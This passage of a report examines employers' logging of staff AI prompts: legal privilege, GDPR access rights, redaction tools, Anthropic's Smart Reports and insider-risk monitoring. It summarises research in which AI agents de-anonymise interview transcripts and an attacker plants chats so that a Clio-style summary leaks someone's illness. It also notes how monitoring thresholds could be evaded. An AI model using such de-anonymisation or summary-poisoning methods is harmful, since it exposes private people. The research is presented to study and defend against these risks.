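Several courts have since sided with Patti, according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* and Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026):

- **Colorado, March 2026.** In *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal court protected a self-represented litigant's AI chats. But it made him name the tool, so that the company he was suing could check whether its confidential information had reached a public AI service, as Westlaw Today's *AI Privilege and Discovery in View of Heppner and Morgan* (2026) explains.
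- **Texas, June 2026.** In *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a judge read a businessman's ChatGPT conversations privately and protected most of them, although he had lawyers. The judge ordered his side to list the lawsuit documents it had shared with ChatGPT.
- **New York, June 2026.** In *Assini v. Hayward*, a state court cancelled a demand that OpenAI hand over material from a self-represented defendant's account.

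The courts disagree partly because the users were in different positions. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the Texas businessman had lawyers too. The Texas rule and the federal rule for civil cases both expressly cover what a party prepares. Rakoff was deciding a criminal case, and followed earlier rulings that the protection exists to shield lawyers' thinking.

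Warner's case therefore looks like the better guide for a worker suing an employer, but the law is far from settled. By mid-2026 no appeal court had reviewed any of these decisions, and none of them binds other courts. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) argues that Rakoff's ruling threatens the legal help that AI tools can provide, which matters most to people who can't afford a lawyer.

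Expert witnesses get less protection, because the other side is entitled to test their methods. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports on a case in which an expert's team used prompts to select documents for her. The federal judge treated those prompts as part of the basis for the expert's opinions. There was no complete record of them.

Employers can also lose protection. Rakoff wrote that Heppner had given up any privilege over his lawyers' information by typing it into Claude. A company could face the same argument if an executive pasted its lawyers' advice into a personal chatbot account. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, suggests that employers may want to monitor staff's AI use partly for this reason.

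#### Chats from before a dispute

Most logged prompts have nothing to do with a lawsuit, so neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covers them. The position is less clear for a worker who asks ChatGPT for help with a discrimination complaint while still in the job. The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* explains that attorney-client privilege does not apply without a lawyer. Work-product protection applies only if a lawsuit is a realistic prospect. The complaint itself is evidence once the worker has sent it to human resources.

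### Asking the employer's AI how to sue the employer

If the customer service worker asks the company's Copilot how to sue the company, attorney-client privilege won't help, because Copilot isn't a lawyer. The work-product argument is also weaker than Warner's, because the people who administer the company's Copilot work for the worker's opponent. Patti accepted that ChatGPT might have "administrators somewhere in the background", but they weren't Warner's opponents.

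Courts have faced a similar problem with workers who emailed their own lawyers on company systems. In *In re Asia Global Crossing* (2005), a New York bankruptcy court asked four questions to decide whether an employee could reasonably expect such emails to stay private:

- Does the company ban personal use of its systems?
- Does it monitor the employee's computer or email?
- Do other people have a right of access to them?
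- Did it tell the employee about these policies, or did the employee know?

Courts have reached different results when employees claim privilege over material on work systems. In *Miller v. Zara* (2017), a New York appeals court found that the retailer's general counsel couldn't expect privacy on a company laptop, partly because of the staff handbook, according to the opinion on Justia. In a 2013 case about hiring by technology companies, the factors were evenly split, and the court preserved the privilege partly because there was no evidence that the employer had actually monitored emails, according to K&L Gates' *In re High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litig*. A Delaware judge, McCormick, let Elon Musk withhold emails in his SpaceX and Tesla accounts during his 2022 dispute with Twitter, but few employees have that much control over who can read their email.

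The best-known ruling in workers' favor is *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), which concerned emails Marina Stengart sent her lawyer from a personal account on a company laptop. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the emails were privileged, and that even a clear policy allowing the company to read them wouldn't be enforceable. But a worker using the company's Copilot is neither writing to a lawyer nor using a personal account.

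No court seems to have applied either test to a workplace AI tool. Most of the *Asia Global Crossing* factors would weigh against a worker who had accepted a notice that administrators could read their chats. The worker's best argument may come from *Miller v. Zara*, where the employee lost privilege but could still claim work-product protection, and the case went back for a judge to review the documents privately. A worker could argue that a prompt hasn't really reached the opponent if nobody at the company has opened it, but that would be much harder to claim once a reviewer had read it.

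English law is just as unsettled. According to A&O Shearman's *The intersection between AI and application of English privilege rules*, the Employment Tribunal hasn't yet considered whether privilege can cover AI chats. The Upper Tribunal has warned that putting client letters into ChatGPT discloses them to the public, and said that closed tools such as Copilot don't carry that risk. But this doesn't settle whether a worker's chats stay privileged when the worker is suing the company that runs the Copilot account.

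### Asking for the records in Europe

Workers in the EU and Britain can use the GDPR to request a copy of their personal data from their employer without suing. The employer usually has one month to respond, or up to three months for complex requests, and the first copy is free. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a patient could use this right to prepare a claim against a dentist and didn't have to give a reason. A worker who suspects that a flag led to their dismissal could therefore ask for their logged prompts, the flag and any insider-risk score.

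The request can also cover what other people typed about the worker. Opinions about a person can be that person's data, so a manager's prompt asking how to get rid of a named worker should be included. In another 2023 case, involving a bank, the court held that people can learn when and why someone consulted their data, but not normally which employee did so. Workers could use that ruling to ask when reviewers opened their prompts.

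The right has several limits:

- It covers the worker's own data, so it usually won't show whether colleagues did the same thing and kept their jobs.
- The employer can remove information that would harm other people's rights, and British law exempts legally privileged material.
- In Britain, the employer only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search.
- The employer doesn't have to keep records in case someone asks for them, so chats that have already expired are gone. Deleting them after a request to avoid handing them over is a crime in Britain.

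In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests for personal data that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Depending on its final wording, the change could make it harder to use these requests to prepare a lawsuit. It would matter most in countries such as Germany, where courts rarely order one side to hand over its files and a dismissed worker may have few other ways to see the prompt log.

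## Can an employer protect its data without reading everyone's prompts?

An employer can mostly protect its data without reading everyone's prompts. Most insiders who leak data do it by accident, and software can stop many of those leaks by warning the worker or blocking the prompt, without anyone reading it. Deliberate theft is harder. To investigate it, an employer needs stored records and sometimes has to read them, but it can usually limit the reading to a few people and a few weeks.

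### Stopping the mistake before the prompt leaves

Software can warn workers before they send sensitive details without letting a reviewer read their prompts, as long as the check runs on the worker's own machine and sends no copy to the employer. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) tested a warning of this kind on ten computer science students, who did everyday tasks such as summarising texts and drafting emails in an imitation of ChatGPT. In the second of two sessions, a panel appeared when they tried to send names, addresses or similar details. It offered to remove each item, replace it with an invented one or make it vaguer, for example by keeping only the year of a date of birth. Students could also ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

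Without the panel, the students concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy. With it, they noticed and protected more private information. Ten students are too few to give a rate, and they always used the panel second, after they had done similar tasks without it. The panel also recognised every item of the kinds it looked for, which no workplace detector does. Staff who see false warnings all day may learn to click past them.

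Redaction software edits prompts automatically. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that replaces each sensitive item with a label, sends the labelled text to the AI vendor and puts the real item back into the answer. The list that matches labels to items stays in the machine's memory and disappears afterwards. The vendor never receives what the program removes, so an employer's archive of the vendor's records wouldn't contain it either.

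Agyemang and colleagues tested several versions on 1,300 synthetic prompts. The table shows how much sensitive material still got out, counting any surviving fragment of at least four characters.

| Type of prompt | Fixed patterns only | Patterns plus recognition of names | Simple requests answered on the machine, the rest redacted and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with personal details | 81% | 15% | 0.6% |
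| Settings files with passwords and keys | 52% | 32% | 6% |
| Company code | 91% | 59% | 31% |
| People described but not named | 100% | 95% | 44% |

Fixed patterns caught every email address and several kinds of access key, but missed every person's name, postal address and password. Software can remove the company's name from a phrase such as "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor" (last row of the table), but anyone who knows the industry may still recognise the person.

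Much of the improvement in the last column comes from a small AI model that runs on the worker's machine. It answered 94% of the prompts with personal details but only 38% of those with code. The prompts it answered never left the machine. Small models do worse than large commercial ones on hard tasks, and the test didn't measure how good the answers were.

Removing details doesn't have to make answers worse. *SPILLage* (2026) reports that one AI agent's success rate on Amazon and eBay tasks rose from 73% to 99% when researchers removed details the tasks didn't need. Similarly, an assistant helping the customer service worker with the complaint needs to know what went wrong with the order but not the card number. But a lawyer asking about an unusual contract may need to include the very terms that identify the client.

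These results support blocking only items with a fixed format, such as card numbers and access keys, and warning staff about names. Blocking every name would stop the customer service worker from answering anyone.

A block also works better if staff have a good approved tool to use instead, though the evidence for this, such as Epoch AI's survey of people with employer-paid subscriptions, is only suggestive. The employer has to buy a licence for each worker. An approved tool protects the company's secrets better than it protects the workers' own, because the employer can search what staff type into it.

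### Smart Reports

Some employers read prompts only to learn how staff use AI. Smart Reports, an Anthropic feature for Claude Enterprise, is meant to give them that information in a summary, but it isn't a tool for catching leaks. It came out of beta on 28 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026).

Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, written during the beta, explains how the feature works. An owner of the organisation's account has to turn it on. An administrator then picks a team, a period of up to 28 days and the products to cover, and can add questions. Claude reads a sample of the team's transcripts, groups the work by type and gives the cost of each group. The report shows what the team produced, what got in its way and which repeated tasks it could automate. A viewer can click on a type of work to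 see its individual sessions, ranked by cost, each with a date and a one-paragraph summary.

Several safeguards limit what the viewer learns about individuals:

- The report shows "User" instead of a name. An owner can allow viewers to reveal names, and the system logs each time someone does.
- Viewers can't ask questions about restricted topics, which include health, union activity, discussions of pay between colleagues, harassment complaints, whistleblowing, religion, politics and feelings about a named person.
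- If Claude recognises a restricted topic in a session, the report counts the session in its totals but gives no summary of it.
- Anthropic tells employers not to use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions.

Customers can't turn off the two safeguards for restricted topics. The last safeguard is only an instruction, and the product doesn't stop a manager from taking a report into account in an appraisal.

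The feature gives customers ten free reports a month, and they pay for more, according to the Taiwanese news report *Anthropic 推出 Claude 智慧報告 監控員工 AI 使用引發倫理爭議* (何, 2026). Anthropic quotes a software engineer at the website company Wix, who describes reports that each draw on tens of thousands of sessions. No compliance team could read that many, so the summary is a more practical and less intrusive way to learn how staff use AI.

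#### The critics' case

In *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, an article on the news site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) doubts that the sessions will stay anonymous and objects that sorting work by cost lets managers judge how efficient their staff seem. The Austrian trade union federation (ÖGB, 2026) similarly warns that employers may use such tools to monitor and rate staff whatever the vendor intends, and wants works councils involved before an employer buys them. The worry is reasonable, since the Barclays monitoring tool began with anonymous data and later tracked individuals.

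Wilkins's doubt about anonymity is based on an earlier Anthropic project. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work. An AI agent with web search matched six of them to specific publications, taking about four minutes and costing less than $0.50 per interview. Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their transcripts released, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

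Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows who the interviewees were, so the true number could be higher. To measure success properly, they wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people with public web pages. The best AI systems named the right person in nearly half of them. Even after software removed the names of people, places and organisations, at least one system could still identify the person in 85% of a sample of previously identifiable interviews.

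The 3.4% figure is the better guide to how often a stranger could identify an ordinary professional, because everyone in the synthetic set had a public web page. Smart Reports also shows only a paragraph about each session, while the researchers had whole interviews, but the person viewing a report isn't a stranger to the staff.

#### Small teams

Suppose a team of six has one person who handles German customers, and a report includes a session summarised as "drafted an apology to a German customer about a late delivery". The team leader would know who "User" is. Owners can let team leaders who aren't administrators run reports on their own groups. Anthropic's reason is that people close to the work can act on the findings, but they are also the most likely to recognise a colleague.

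Anthropic's guide sets no minimum team size. Its own research system, introduced in *Clio* (2024), is stricter. Clio groups similar conversations and describes only the groups, leaving out small ones. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 chats as an example of the cut-off. An employer could similarly refuse to run reports on small teams and hide individual sessions.

Group summaries aren't completely safe either. Using a local copy of Clio and invented medical chats, Annamalai and colleagues showed that someone who plants conversations in the system can make a summary reveal another person's illness. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described fixes it was exploring. Outside testers it later hired failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test didn't include this kind of attacker. In an office, a more likely problem is that a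 manager recognises someone's work from a summary.

A stronger protection is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a system publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system that summarises chats under this limit. For any possible result, it requires that

P(result with the chat) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ,

and the same with the two sides swapped. If δ is close to zero and ε is 0.1, including a particular chat can make any result at most about 11% more likely. The system adds random noise to the size of each group of chats and skips groups that look too small. It then picks at most five keywords per chat from a fixed list, adds noise to the keyword counts, and has a language model write the summary from the most common keywords alone.

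Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers one chat, but a worker may have written hundreds. With 100 chats and the same ε, the factor becomes e^10, or about 22,000, which is too large to offer meaningful protection. To protect the worker, an employer would have to treat all of their chats as one record, which would add noise and make the summaries vaguer. The method suits a company of 10,000 much better than a team of six, whose chats would mostly fall below the minimum size.

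#### Misclassified topics

The restricted-topic safeguard works only if Claude recognises the topic. For example, if 200 sessions in a report touch on a restricted topic and Claude recognises 95% of them, the other ten get an ordinary summary that a manager can open. Anthropic's guide gives no error rate, so the real number of missed sessions could be much lower or higher.

Some sessions will be hard to classify. A worker who asks for help comparing five salaries in a spreadsheet may be analysing a budget or preparing a joint complaint about pay. Someone who asks Claude to reschedule meetings around a weekly clinic appointment reveals something about their health in what looks like a scheduling task.

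Other sensitive sessions don't clearly fall under any restricted topic. For example, the customer service worker says that a customer is probably right and asks how to apologise without admitting fault. The worker's doubt about the company could appear in a summary.

#### Another route to the same text

An employer that has hidden names in Smart Reports may still be able to identify workers through Anthropic's analytics page, which lists members and shows spending. For example, if a report shows an unnamed session that cost $90 and only one team member spent that much in the month, anyone who can open both can probably identify the worker.

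Owners can get the full text of chats directly, through a data export or the Compliance API, and Anthropic promotes connecting Claude's data to compliance dashboards that flag problems automatically. The safeguards in Smart Reports therefore restrain team leaders much more than they restrain the company. A company that wanted to restrain itself would have to limit these other routes too, for example by requiring two people to approve any export of chats.

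### What triggered review can miss

An employer could store prompts but let people read them only after a trigger, such as a serious data loss alert or a client's report that its files have leaked. Most workers' prompts would then go unread. European employers must already choose the least intrusive method that works, and this one fits that rule well.

Security teams can fairly object that a patient thief may never set off a trigger. Gelman and colleagues describe a type of insider who stays calm, watches for an opportunity and may persuade a careless colleague to leak the data. Such people are hard to detect, and most of the methods the review lists for finding them involve analysing logs or modelling behaviour.

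Microsoft's example thresholds for its insider-risk score start at ten events a day, so a worker who took nine files a day could take 2,250 in a year of 250 working days without reaching the first threshold. If they had done so since their first week, it wouldn't look unusual compared with their past activity either.

Reading every prompt probably wouldn't catch an employee whose individual requests all look like ordinary work. The pattern appears only over months, and software can look for it in counts of files and prompts, using codes instead of names. A person would need to read the text only when a pattern stood out. The security side's best argument therefore supports keeping records longer much more than it supports letting more people read them.

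Short retention makes leaks harder to investigate. If an employer deletes chats after 30 days and learns of a leak in month six, it can't check what the suspect typed in month one. But keeping everything for years creates an archive that hackers could steal and opposing lawyers could demand. A reasonable compromise is to keep activity counts for a year or more and the text for a much shorter time, with longer retention for the few jobs that involve the most valuable files. Gelman and colleagues likewise recommend matching surveillance to the observed risk and collecting only what the task requires.

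None of this helps with a thief who photographs the screen, and some careful leaks will get past every system described here.

### Limits on the people who look

An employer that stores prompts can still limit what people do with them. The evidence that these limits work is mostly indirect, because nobody seems to have compared workplaces with and without them.

| Limit | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Main cost | Evidence |
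|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short retention** | Old prompts | Recent prompts, and copies in other archives | The employer can't trace leaks it discovers late; brokers have to keep their business records for years | Deletion works if no copies remain |
| **Wall between reviewers and managers** | Workers' frank questions, from the person who decides their pay | The same questions, to the reviewers | Separate staff, which small firms may not have | Freelancers relied less on AI when someone assessing them could see it |
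| **Log of who looked** | Workers, from casual snooping | Anything a reviewer has already read | Someone independent has to check the log | No known test |
| **Right to see and contest a flag** | Workers whom the software or a reviewer got wrong | The prompt itself, which a reviewer has usually read by then | Staff time, and a warning to real thieves | One question would have cleared up the football nickname at BT |

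To keep prompts from managers, an employer has to limit what security staff report to them, as well as who can use the monitoring software. Security staff could tell a manager that a worker needs training on client data without passing on the prompt. They would have to share more if the employer wanted to discipline the worker, so that the worker could answer the allegation. A small firm could pay an outside company to review the software's alerts, though that company would then read prompts too.

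The log in Smart Reports records when a viewer reveals names, but Anthropic's guide doesn't mention telling the worker. An employer could go further by publishing how many times viewers revealed names each quarter, or by giving the log to a works council. Either step would take little effort. Neither would expose a manager who recognised someone from a summary, because that manager wouldn't have needed to reveal the name.

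Giving workers the right to contest a flag takes more time, but the amount is manageable if the detector is reasonably accurate. The employer with 10,000 staff and a detector that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 1,000 gets about 380 flags a day, of which 200 are false. If workers spent five minutes replying to each flag, the replies would take about 32 hours a day across the company, and reviewers would need more time to read them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, there would be almost 2,200 flags and more than 180 hours of replies a day, so the employer would do better to fix the detector first.

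Telling workers about every flag would also alert the few who are stealing data. To avoid this, an employer can delay the notice while it investigates a specific suspicion, with a fixed deadline for telling the worker. A pasted card number needs no secret investigation, so the worker can see the flag as soon as the software raises it.
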